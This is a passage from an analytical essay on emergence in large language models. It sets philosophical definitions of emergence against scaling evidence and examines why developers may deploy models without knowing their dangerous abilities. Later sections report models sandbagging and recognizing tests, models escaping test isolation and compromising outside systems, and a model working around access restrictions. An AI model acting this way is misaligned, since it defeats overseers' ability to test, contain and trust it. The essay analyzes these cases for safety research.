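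The Game of Life shows the difference. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. The glider, mentioned earlier, has five live cells and returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. In empty space it will have moved a million cells after four million steps, and nobody has to run the game to know that. The R pentomino is another pattern of five cells, but it grows irregularly and throws off gliders and debris. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

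Chalmers uses gliders in the Game of Life as an example of weak emergence, because people who have only read the game's rules don't expect them. But the path of a glider in empty space doesn't seem weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, because we can calculate it without simulating each step.

Bedau argues that weak emergence does not depend on human ignorance, because even a being that could calculate far faster than we can would still have to go through every step. Not everyone accepts this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses weak emergence under the heading "Novelty as Unpredictability", and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a definition based on what can be derived must be about knowledge rather than the world.

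Bedau's definition also makes weak emergence very hard to establish, because it requires showing that there is no shortcut at all. John Conway, who devised the Game of Life, proved that its patterns can carry out any computation. So no single shortcut works for every pattern, but there may still be one for any particular pattern. Nobody seems to have proved a comparable result about a language model's abilities. A failed extrapolation of test scores shows only that one shortcut didn't work. A successful one wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would be based on measurements of smaller models, not derived from the rules by which networks learn.

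### Emergence that can be deduced

For Butterfield, emergent behaviour can be fully deducible, but it has to be novel and robust compared with the behaviour of something else, such as the system's own parts or smaller systems of the same kind.

One of Butterfield's examples is a magnet in which each atom points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. For a single atom, the average direction is

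$$m = \tanh(h)$$

where $h$ stands for the applied magnetic field divided by the temperature. As $h$ goes from strongly negative to strongly positive, $m$ rises smoothly from −1 to +1. With more atoms the exact calculation is much harder, but it is easy in the extreme case where all $N$ atoms always point the same way:

$$m = \tanh(Nh)$$

$h$ has to go from about −1.5 to 1.5 to take $m$ from −0.9 to +0.9 for one atom, but only from about −0.0000015 to 0.0000015 for a million atoms. The curve becomes steeper as $N$ grows, but has a true jump only when $N$ is infinite.

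Butterfield derives the jump from the theory of the atoms by letting $N$ go to infinity. Real magnets are finite, so they show only the steep rise, which Butterfield counts as emergent in a weaker sense. Two of Butterfield's four examples don't involve a singular limit of this kind.

*Emergence* treats jumps and novelty as separate, since either can occur without the other. Water's density changes abruptly when it boils, but the survey describes no difference in kind between a liquid and a gas, because changing the pressure and temperature together can turn one into the other without any break. A glass forms gradually as a liquid cools, but the survey treats it as something new.

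This makes it harder to compare abilities that appear in larger models with freezing or magnetism. Butterfield endorses the philosopher Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system, such as a kettle of water, has a phase transition if an infinitely large version would have a true jump and the real system is large enough. Applying this test requires knowing what happens as the system grows without limit, and there is no agreed account of that for a language model's ability to add. Physicists also describe most phase transitions with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and not in the other, such as the magnetization of a magnet. *Emergence* credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison "concrete and rigorous". That seems too generous, because the survey goes on to say that researchers are still struggling to find agreed measures that show clear discontinuities.

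The definitions so far, together with one that the next part explains, compare as follows:

| | What makes something emergent | Must it be abrupt? | Must it be unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | It can't be deduced from the parts | No | Yes, even for the archangel |
| Anderson | It needs new concepts and laws | No | Often is in practice, for people who start from the basic laws |
| Chalmers, strong | It can't be deduced from the parts | No | Yes, for a perfect reasoner |
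| Chalmers, weak | It is unexpected | No | Yes, for some observer who knows the low-level principles |
| Bedau | It can be derived only by simulation | No | Yes, for anyone who hasn't run the simulation |
| Butterfield | It is novel and robust | No | No |
| Krakauer and colleagues | A simpler description predicts it | No | No |

### A description that leaves out the details

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word, for language models, for cases where a coarse-grained description captures how the network does something. They require the description to screen off the details. In the notation introduced earlier, where $a$ is the detailed state of the system and $\Phi(a)$ the summary, this means roughly that

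$$P(\text{later behaviour} \mid a) \approx P(\text{later behaviour} \mid \Phi(a))$$

Once you know the summary, knowing the details as well barely improves the prediction.

They use the flow of a fluid as an example. A cubic centimetre of water contains about $3\times10^{22}$ molecules, and it takes six numbers to give the position and momentum of each one. But for water flowing slowly and steadily through a pipe, engineers need only the pressure difference $\Delta p$, the pipe's radius $r$ and length $L$, and the viscosity $\mu$, a measure of how thick the liquid is. The volume that flows through per second is

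$$Q = \frac{\pi r^4 \Delta p}{8\mu L}$$

Doubling a pipe's radius increases the flow sixteenfold, and no fact about any single molecule would improve that prediction. The same formula works for oil, with a different viscosity. Fluid flow is emergent in this sense even though nothing changes abruptly.

By contrast, the program mentioned earlier, which does nothing useful until its last control loop is in place, improves abruptly only because it was unfinished. Once finished, it does have a useful higher-level description. If it sorts lists, for example, knowing that is enough to predict its output without knowing about the circuits it runs on. Krakauer and colleagues accept that all engineered systems screen off details in this way, but note that people rarely call them emergent, because somebody designed them to do what they do. The example therefore shows only that a jump isn't evidence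 of a higher-level description, even though this program has one.

According to the paper, people typically call something emergent when at least some of five conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organization, which allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organization allows a new description.
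- Compression: the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, from which it can put together everything it needs to represent.
- Generalization: what the system acquires for one task helps it with others.

Only criticality involves abruptness, and a system can be emergent without it. Even there, the rapid change has to come with a new organization.

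For language models, the most important part of the paper is its distinction between "knowledge-out" and "knowledge-in" systems. In a knowledge-out system, such as a gas or a crystal, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complicated behaviour by following simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In a knowledge-in system, such as an animal, an economy or a language model, much of the complexity comes from the surroundings. Training on an enormous amount of text has adjusted each of a language model's parameters individually.

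Knowledge-in systems can still be emergent. Birds in a flock keep apart, line up and stay together by following evolved rules, and a few variables describe how the whole flock avoids obstacles. But we have less reason to expect a simple summary of a trained network than of a gas, because gas molecules are interchangeable and can be averaged, while each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters has its own value. Krakauer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model has a separate internal counterpart for everything in its environment. Such a model would perform very well without any coarse-graining, so good performance is not enough to show emergence.

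They are less convincing when they add that we would hardly call a behaviour emergent if training had "programmed" it. If an engineer copied a trained network's parameters into a second network by hand, the two networks would be identical, and any summary of one would describe the other. How a network got its parameters affects how likely it is to have a simple description, but once the parameters are fixed, their origin makes no difference to whether it has one.

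The paper treats "emergent intelligence" as a separate question, defining it as the use of a few general ideas to solve a wide range of problems quickly and efficiently. In 2025 it considered this unproven for language models. It also called the evidence for emergent capabilities in these models provocative but incomplete. *Emergence* overstates that position by reporting that the paper argues language models do have such capabilities.

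### The board inside the Othello model

The best-known candidate for emergence in this sense comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Researchers trained a network of the kind used in language models only on lists of legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could then read the state of the board, square by square, from the network's internal activity.

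A board position summarizes a game. The position and whose turn it is determine the legal moves, however the players got there. One can also update the position after each move without going back to the beginning, so it fits Carroll and Parola's definition exactly.

So far, though, this is a fact about Othello and might not be one about the network. A table could list every possible sequence of moves with the legal replies to each. Someone with a board could predict every reply in the table, even though no part of the table represented a board. This is why Krakauer and colleagues say that outward behaviour alone cannot establish emergence in such systems.

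To test whether the network uses its board, the team that trained it edited its internal activity so that, for example, one disc appeared black instead of white. They then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and the predictions mostly changed as expected. Krakauer and colleagues first call the representation "causally relevant", but then describe the evidence that it produces the moves as weak, without saying why. One possible reason is that such edits show that the network can use the board, but not how much it also relies on other information. To rule out reliance on other information, researchers would have to vary everything except the board and find that the predictions stayed the same.

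Another study objected that the network's internal model amounts to a "bag of heuristics". The network may have a great many narrow rules, each covering something like a move on one particular square when a certain neighbour is occupied, rather than one general method for flipping discs. If so, the network compresses the board less than the original papers implied.

This seems a good objection to saying that the network has discovered the rules of Othello, but a weaker one to emergence. The formula for flow through a pipe is useful even though the collisions between molecules are messy. Similarly, if the network's internal board predicts its moves, and changing that board changes them, then the board works as a summary, however untidy the process that maintains it. But the summary may fail in unusual positions that the narrow rules don't cover. A network can also predict legal moves well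 and still confuse two positions that happen to allow the same moves. Krakauer and colleagues cite recent work for the related point that good next-token prediction is a poor guide to whether a model has an accurate picture of the world.

Krakauer and colleagues point out that the Othello result involves no increase in scale. It also involves no jump in a test score. One of the strongest cases for emergence in a network of this kind is therefore not emergence in the sense Wei and colleagues meant.

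### Evidence from other networks

Krakauer and colleagues mention one candidate in which performance did change quickly, a study where the loss fell sharply as the network acquired a new internal structure for syntax. This matches the experiments on BERT by Chen and colleagues, discussed earlier. "Some attention heads link grammatically related words" is a short description of a large network, and it predicts when the network will get better at grammar. There is also fairly good evidence that these links caused the later improvement, because preventing them prevented it.

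Krakauer and colleagues also consider double descent, in which a network's loss on new examples falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again. Some researchers see this as emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues disagree because fitting a straight line to data can produce the same pattern. They do accept an emergent capability in unpublished 2025 work by Guth and Ménard on a type of network that processes images. At the peak between the two falls, the statistical pattern of the network's weights changed from one mathematical form to another, which suggests that the network had reorganized itself.

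Results from larger models are mixed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models produced its answers. According to a passage that Krakauer and colleagues quote, they found great complexity even in simple cases, and could apparently describe the mechanisms faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". This is evidence against a compact description, at least at the level of detail they used. But a complete account of the molecules flowing through a pipe would also be overwhelmingly large. The question is whether a shorter account predicts nearly as well, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

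Havlík cites another 2025 study, which tracked the routes individual training examples take through a large language model as it learns. These routes were more or less random at first. As the model went from memorizing to generalizing, they became more structured and overlapped more between examples. This is roughly what one would expect if the network were compressing what it had learned, but finding shared routes does not yet provide a description that predicts the model's answers.

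The scaling law for loss, a smooth and predictable curve, may be a better parallel to the physics of gases than any single ability. In a passage that Havlík quotes, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their formulas might resemble the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature whatever the molecules are like, and hoped that someone would find the underlying theory. Du and colleagues' results strengthen the parallel, because among models trained on the same data, a model's size didn't help predict its performance once its loss was known. But the loss describes networks only from the outside, so it doesn't meet Krakauer and colleagues' full standard.

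### Havlík's case for emergence in every large network

Havlík thinks the debates about metrics, loss thresholds and prompts all miss what makes an ability emergent. A network can recognize a cat or translate a sentence because of how its artificial neurons interact, even though each neuron does only simple sums and can do neither task alone. For Havlík, this makes the network's abilities emergent, whether or not they appear suddenly and whatever the metric.

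Part of the argument is a good objection to defining emergence by scale. If companies had only ever built very large models, which acquired all their abilities easily, nobody would have seen a small model fail. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, nobody could then have called any ability emergent, even though the models would be exactly the same inside. Whether an ability is emergent in any deeper sense shouldn't depend on which other models someone has trained.

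Havlík also rejects the argument that abilities aren't truly emergent if they depend on examples in the prompt. A worked example and the question that follows it are both just patterns of numbers in the network's input. The response comes from the whole network acting on the whole input, and without input a network does nothing.

This use of the word covers far too much. Chalmers considered defining emergence as a whole having properties that its parts lack, but rejected the idea because it would apply to filing cabinets and decks of cards. Another of Chalmers's examples is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A single neuron of the simplest kind, which adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold, can't do this, but three together can. The first fires if at least one input is on, the second fires if both are, and the third fires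 if the first does and the second doesn't. If an ability is emergent whenever the network has it and no single neuron does, then even this three-neuron network has an emergent ability.

Rogers and Luccioni found a still broader definition in the literature, which counts any property that a model learned from its training data as emergent. Anything that a small network had learned would qualify. Rogers and Luccioni also count as large language models the old programs that only record how often words follow one another in a large collection of text. Such a program learns that "of" often follows "because", which would be an emergent property under this definition.

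Havlík has a stronger argument, drawing on Bedau, that there may be no way to work out what a network will be able to do except by training it. Havlík puts this cautiously, as a hypothetical assumption, and supports it with the networks' nonlinearity and their sensitivity to tiny changes. Nonlinearity matters because if each layer only added and scaled its inputs, any number of layers would be equivalent to one. But a nonlinear system can still have shortcuts. The rules of the Game of Life are nonlinear, yet we can calculate where a glider will be without simulating every step.

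A reliable ability also lets people predict a model's answers without running the network. If a model adds correctly, anyone can predict its answer to 556 plus 497 by doing the sum. But Bedau requires a derivation from the network's own rules, so someone would first have to show from the parameters that the network adds. If they did, the model's answers would no longer be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, although the ability would be just as impressive.

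### What evidence would decide

Havlík and Krakauer and colleagues disagree partly about what the word "emergence" means. A large network has abilities that its single neurons lack, and no experiment could show otherwise, so if having such abilities is enough for emergence, the question is already settled. Their factual disagreement is about whether anyone can connect what the neurons do with what the whole network can do. Havlík says no analytical method can get from one to the other, in either direction. Krakauer and colleagues leave this open and ask researchers to look for a description at a level between the two.

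Three-digit addition shows what such a description might look like. Suppose researchers find a small pattern of activity that seems to record whether the units column has produced a carry. For 556 plus 497, the model should answer 1053, but if they switch off only that carry, it should answer 1043. If they change other details of the network's activity while keeping the digits and carries the same, the answer should stay at 1053. If the model passed these tests on thousands of new sums, a few digits and carries would predict its answers better than any outsider could from billions of parameters. If it had learned a large collection of fragments instead, switching off the carry would probably produce nonsense, or work for some sums and fail for others.

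The length of the description also matters, because a list of 10,000 narrow rules might predict the answers equally well but would hardly be a summary. To connect the result with scale, researchers would also have to look for the carry in smaller models from the same family. If they found it in all the models that can add and in none that can't, larger size would have brought a new internal organization. If the smaller models had it too but used it unreliably, the larger ones would only be doing the same thing better.

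Such a finding would support emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense and count against it in Bedau's, because a compact mechanism worked out from the network's parameters would be a shortcut. If years of searching turned up no compact description, that would support emergence in Bedau's sense and count against it in Krakauer and colleagues'. Calling an ability emergent because researchers have explained it simply is therefore nearly the opposite of calling it emergent because nobody can.

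So far, the evidence for a simple internal description is strongest for narrow skills in fairly small networks, such as grammar in BERT, copying in the Pythia models and tracking the board in Othello. In each case, researchers changed something inside the network and the behaviour changed with it. The evidence discussed here is weaker for the broad abilities of large models, such as passing exams or writing programs.

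## Which claim the argument about risky deployment needs

The argument that a company may deploy a dangerous model without knowing what it can do doesn't depend on abilities being sudden or emergent, and it requires them to be unpredictable only for some of the decisions that developers make. People who worry about such deployments often cite sudden or emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the worry in their introduction, where they write that larger models might one day acquire dangerous abilities "without warning".

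### The argument, premise by premise

Anderljung and colleagues gave an influential version of the argument in 2023, which they called the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". They write in their summary that dangerous abilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release. They add that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that models spread quickly through theft, imitation or open publication. Together these problems make a mistake about a model's abilities hard to undo.

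The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, gives similar reasons why the risks are hard to manage. New abilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably", researchers understand little about how models work internally, and tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

Written out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

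1. A new model may have an ability or a tendency that could cause serious harm.
2. The developers may not know this when they decide whether to deploy the model.
3. If they had known, they would have held the model back or added safeguards.
4. So they may deploy a dangerous model that they would otherwise have held back or made safer.

The conclusion follows only if the unknown ability is also the harmful one, and many examples of unknown behaviour are harmless. Anderljung and colleagues mention a user who found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. This shows that OpenAI didn't know everything about the model. But developers presumably search much harder for an ability to help with weapons than for odd replies to nonsense words, so the number of quirks they miss is a poor guide to the number of dangerous abilities they miss.

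The premise about what developers would have done can also be false. A company under pressure from competitors might release a model it knows to be dangerous, and then better knowledge wouldn't help. Or a company might realize that it doesn't know whether its model is dangerous, and act cautiously for that reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

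Ignorance therefore leads to a bad decision mainly when developers treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a separate category for models whose tests have found no severe risk but left a lot of uncertainty. The developer would restrict who can obtain the model's parameters and watch closely for new evidence, perhaps for a year, before treating the model as safe.

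### Forecasting and detection

"Unpredictably and undetected" describes two different failures. Forecasting an ability means saying that a model will have it before anyone has trained the model. Detecting it means finding it in a model that exists. Developers can fail at either without failing at the other:

| | Tests find the ability | Tests miss the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forecast it | The developers know before training, and tests confirm it | The developers have a warning that their tests don't confirm |
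| Nobody forecast it | The developers find out after training | The developers don't know |

When the time comes to decide on public release, the developers are completely in the dark only if both have failed.

A forecast also affects how much comfort a clean test should give. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that a model has some dangerous ability, and $d$ the chance that the tests find it if it is there. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the probability that the model has the ability despite a clean result is

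$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose the tests catch the ability nine times out of ten. If $p$ was 10%, a clean result lowers it to about 1%. If $p$ was 60%, a clean result lowers it only to about 13%, which is still high for an ability like helping with a biological weapon. A developer with no usable forecast doesn't know which case applies, and usually doesn't know $d$ either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against reading too much into clean results from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have few resources or little access to the system.

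### What happens if each claim is false

Suppose a dangerous ability improves gradually, by a few percentage points with each of ten successive models. If nobody tests for it, the developers of the tenth model know as little about it as if it had first appeared in that model.

Suppose the ability isn't emergent. A model might be able to recite instructions for making a poison only because a document in its training data contained them. Such recall requires no new organization inside the network. The developers could still be unaware of the ability, just as PaLM's developers were unaware of the translated sentences in its training data.

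The argument can work without unpredictability too. Even if someone could have forecast an ability by fitting a curve to the scores of smaller models, it can go unnoticed before release if nobody fits the curve and the tests don't cover it. OpenAI had a forecast of GPT-4's programming scores because it had decided in advance to make one.

In the opposite case, the ability takes every forecaster by surprise, but the tests before release are good enough to find it. The developers then know about it when they decide whether to release the model, and the argument fails for public release, however abrupt, unpredictable or emergent the ability was. (The decision about releasing Claude Mythos Preview, discussed below, is a useful comparison.)

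So the central premise is that the developers don't know what a model can do when they decide whether to deploy it. Unpredictability can cause this, but so can a rushed schedule, a test nobody thought of, or results that never reached the person deciding.

### Decisions that come before the tests

Developers have to rely on forecasts for several important decisions they make before they can test the finished model. The clearest example is whether to train the model at all.

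METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can pose risks to the public long before release. Someone could steal its parameters, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended while the company is using or training it. A test just before public release comes too late for all three risks. METR also considers training much less reversible than deployment. A company can stop outsiders from misusing a model by taking it offline, and can end the risk from internal use by stopping that use. But it can't control a stolen copy, and theft is possible as long as the company keeps the parameters.

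Security against theft is one decision that requires a forecast. A company has to protect a model's parameters from the moment they exist, and strong protection takes time to build. How much protection is worthwhile depends on what the model will be able to do. If the company prepares for a model that can only summarize documents but ends up with one that can plan an attack on a power grid, its tests may reveal that ability, but the model will already be on computers that aren't secure enough to hold it.

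Internal use is a less clear case, because developers can test a finished model before their colleagues start using it, though whether they do so is a matter of policy. METR asks companies to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies' safety policies explicitly cover internal use, with tests before it begins. In a survey of 51 experts, cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 98% agreed at least somewhat that leading AI companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94% that they should do so before training.

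OpenAI's recent policies cover these earlier decisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" threshold of ability, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. To follow such a rule, developers need to know when a half-trained model has reached the threshold or is about to. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was on hold while it ran smaller ones to gather evidence about how the model would behave (quoted in Constellation Research, 2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for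 research, internal deployment and external deployment.

The tests themselves can be risky. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of another company's systems. To decide how strongly to isolate a model during a test, developers need some idea of what it can do before they test it, and better tests alone can't give them that.

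Testing during training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that training a leading model can take months. A developer who tests a checkpoint every week needs to forecast only a week ahead, but must still decide to start training before running any of these tests.

### Why tests may miss an ability

There are several reasons to think that tests before release miss some dangerous abilities, so unpredictability probably matters for more than these earlier decisions. More careful testing would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

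A general-purpose model might be able to do far too many things for anyone to test them all. Even for a single behaviour, seeing it in a test proves more than not seeing it. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of 100 tests designed to catch a model lying. One lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but 100 honest answers prove only that it didn't lie in those 100 scenarios. A model that lies in 1% of such scenarios will pass all 100 tests about 37% of the time, and in a million uses it will lie about 10,000 times. This assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice,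 yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

Elicitation also improves after release, as users find better prompts, connect models to search engines and other software, build them into larger programs and train them further on specialized data. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a short risk assessment of released models about every three months. This works only if the developer can still change or withdraw the model, and nobody can recall a model whose parameters are freely available online.

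Some of these later improvements may come from a clever prompt that draws out an ability the model already had, which a better test before release could have found. Others may come from further training that adds an ability the model didn't have. No test of the original model, under the conditions of its release, could have found such an ability. To anticipate it, the developer would have had to train the model further in the same way or forecast what other people would do with it. Unpredictability therefore matters again at public release, but the developer then has to predict, in part, how ingenious other people will be.

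Models may also behave differently when researchers test them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in experiments some have performed worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to fix than a lack of test questions, because if a model recognizes a whole type of test, more questions of that type may add almost no information.

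### The gap between one model and the next

How abruptly an ability appears affects how much warning developers get and how much they can infer from the previous model. Both depend more on the difference between successive models that developers actually train than on the shape of a curve through every possible model.

The invented task B from earlier, where success follows a smooth S-shaped curve, shows why. A developer's successive models, trained with $10^{24}$, $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, would succeed about 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. The ability goes from mostly absent to almost reliable in two generations without any jump in the curve.

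More generally, suppose that each model uses $F$ times as much computation as the one before, and let $k$ be the steepness of the curve, which is the 3 in the formula for task B. The largest possible rise between neighbouring models is then

$$\tanh\left(\frac{k\log_{10}F}{4}\right)$$

and it occurs when the two models lie equally far on either side of the midpoint. For task B, this gives:

| Increase in computation per model | Largest rise in success | From | To |
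|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 22 points | 39% | 61% |
| 3 times | 34 points | 33% | 67% |
| 10 times | 64 points | 18% | 82% |
| 100 times | 91 points | 5% | 95% |

A developer can therefore get more warning from a smooth curve by taking smaller steps. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a standard based on this reasoning, under which companies would avoid large jumps between models. Regulators could define a large jump as some multiple of the computation used for the largest model known to be safe, with an allowance for more efficient training methods. But the steps have often been large. Wei notes that Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so each was roughly eight times the size of the one before.

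Smaller steps help much less if the ability is abrupt. If $k$ were 30 instead of 3, doubling the computation could raise success by 98 points. To keep the rise below 22 points, the developer would need a new model for every 7% increase in computation. With a discontinuity, no step would be small enough. The argument therefore doesn't depend on abruptness, but abruptness would weaken one of the main remedies. It would also make testing checkpoints during training less effective, since an ability could appear between checkpoints.

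How much warning a 5% success rate gives depends on the kind of harm. A low success rate may be enough for someone who can check the result and try again. With such a user, the model trained with $10^{24}$ operations is already dangerous, and a developer who waits for a success rate of 50% will act one model generation too late. If a failed attempt would alert the police, a model that succeeds 50% of the time may still be too unreliable to be of much use.

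The assurance that one safe model gives about the next also depends on the two being comparable. Anderljung and colleagues consider a rule that would exempt any new model expected to perform worse than a model already shown to lack dangerous abilities. They point out that the new model may have used less computation but a better algorithm or better data, and that nobody may know whether that difference matters. Computation in initial training has also become a worse measure of the gap between models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent progress has come increasingly from further training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Two models that used similar amounts of computation in initial training could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

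### What emergence would change

Another way to find out what a model can do is to look inside it, and emergence can limit this method. If an ability belongs to the organization of the whole network, examining the neurons one by one won't reveal it, just as examining single molecules won't reveal the pressure of a gas. This would be a serious problem for a developer who relied on inspecting individual neurons. But developers discover abilities mostly by running models and watching what they do, and such tests work equally well whether or not the ability is emergent.

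Emergence in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues would help developers, because it requires a compact description that predicts the network's behaviour, which could make abilities easier to forecast and detect. Suppose researchers had such a description for a dangerous ability, like the digits and carries imagined earlier for addition. They could look for the same mechanism in a smaller model that used it unreliably, or in a model they suspected of underperforming on purpose. In the second case, they might detect the ability without the model displaying it.

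Emergence in Bedau's sense would have roughly the opposite effect. If developers can find out what a network does only by running it, no theory can replace testing, and they face all the gaps in testing described above. So someone who says only that dangerous abilities are "emergent" hasn't said whether this makes them harder to find. For now, developers can't rely much on inspection in either case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that methods for explaining models' inner workings depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

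Companies also use the word when reasoning about safety. OpenAI gives "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why its safety documentation can't easily be as rigorous as that for aircraft or nuclear power plants. This argument requires only that each new model behaves in ways that evidence about the previous one doesn't cover, so it would be just as good without the word "emergent".

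### Whether smooth curves are reassuring

A May 2023 news article from the Stanford University institute HAI, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, drew a strong conclusion about safety from Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics. It described the fear that making a model bigger could unleash something unpredictable and malevolent, and suggested that people could perhaps "put that particular concern about AI to bed". It also said that nobody need worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, an AI with human-level ability at most kinds of task. If it arrives, Schaeffer told the institute, "we should be able to see it coming".

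The reasoning seems to be that sharp jumps disappear under a better metric, so abilities improve smoothly, so people will be able to foresee dangerous ones. Even if the first step were true of every ability, the others wouldn't follow. A smooth curve can be very hard to extend, as the forecasting record shows, and a forecast helps only if someone makes it for the right ability. The article also quotes Schaeffer as saying that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments didn't address this claim about emergence, because they compared the scores of whole models and didn't examine their parts.

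Rescoring the GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers did not change the answers themselves. If they had been attempts to break into a computer, the same number would have succeeded however they were scored.

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues reply, much as Wei does, that exact success is often what matters in practice, for example in how often a self-driving car crashes. They add that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would forecast exact success. For example, if a model has to divide 12 by 4, 48 could be graded as a better answer than 5, because the model only chose the wrong operation, or as a worse one, because it is further from 3. The two ways of grading could lead to different forecasts of when models will get the answer right.

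The choice is even harder for real tasks, because many are long chains of steps. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that people may not know how to break such a task into measurable steps until they have solved it. The post concludes that even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not show which tasks the model will solve that one with a tenth of the computation cannot.

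Harm that depends on exact success doesn't always arrive more suddenly than the steps improve. Suppose a harmful task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it completes the whole task only about 12% of the time. But if the person using the model can recognize a failed step and repeat it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 82% of the time. The chance of completing the task has risen by about 70 percentage points with no change in the model, so a developer who tested only complete, unaided attempts would have badly underestimated the danger.

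The Stanford article is right, though, that a developer who tracks partial progress on dangerous tasks, with enough questions to detect rare successes, will often get earlier warning than one who waits for complete solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues' work is a good reason to run such tests and to doubt that a score of zero means no ability. This weakens the claim that dangerous abilities will arrive without warning, but it does little to show that developers will have run the right tests before they make a decision.

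### Abilities and aims

The argument's opening premise mentions both an ability and a tendency, because developers can know what a model is able to do without knowing what it will try to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these capabilities and propensities, and considers current tests unreliable for both. Anderljung and colleagues similarly ask for separate assessments of dangerous abilities and controllability, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer or user intends. They expect controllability to be harder to assess.

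Not knowing what a model can do and not knowing how it will behave can each be dangerous without the other. A model that does what users ask may have an unknown ability to help with a crime, and a user may ask for that help. Or the developers may know that a model can write and run software, but not that it will ignore a restriction that gets in the way of its task.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something close to the second case. The company had given some staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In use, the model did things that earlier tests had not revealed, including working around restrictions on what it could access. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited use.

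Abilities and tendencies are hard to separate in this case. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, while the new one often kept trying. If a model stops early, we learn little about what it could have done by persisting. A change in tendency can therefore look like a new ability, and can also reveal one that already existed.

The scaling curves and metrics discussed so far mostly concern abilities rather than aims. Someone could forecast a model's score on every programming benchmark and still not know whether it would disobey an instruction in order to finish a program. Aims are also harder to test. A correct solution is good evidence of ability because a model that can't solve a problem usually can't fake a solution. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims, since a model with bad aims can behave well during a test if it recognizes the test.

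This makes it more valuable to know what a model can do. If developers can show that a model can't cause some serious harm, even with good elicitation, they don't need to know whether it would try. Once a model has the ability, they have to rely on its aims and on the safeguards around it.

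## A test case: the cyber ability of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, which use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner wouldn't allow. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests, in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, mostly ones that maintain important software, so they could start fixing such flaws before comparable models became common.

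Carlini and colleagues write that these abilities "emerged very quickly", which is a claim about speed. Two paragraphs later they write that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements, which is a claim about training.

### How abrupt the gain was

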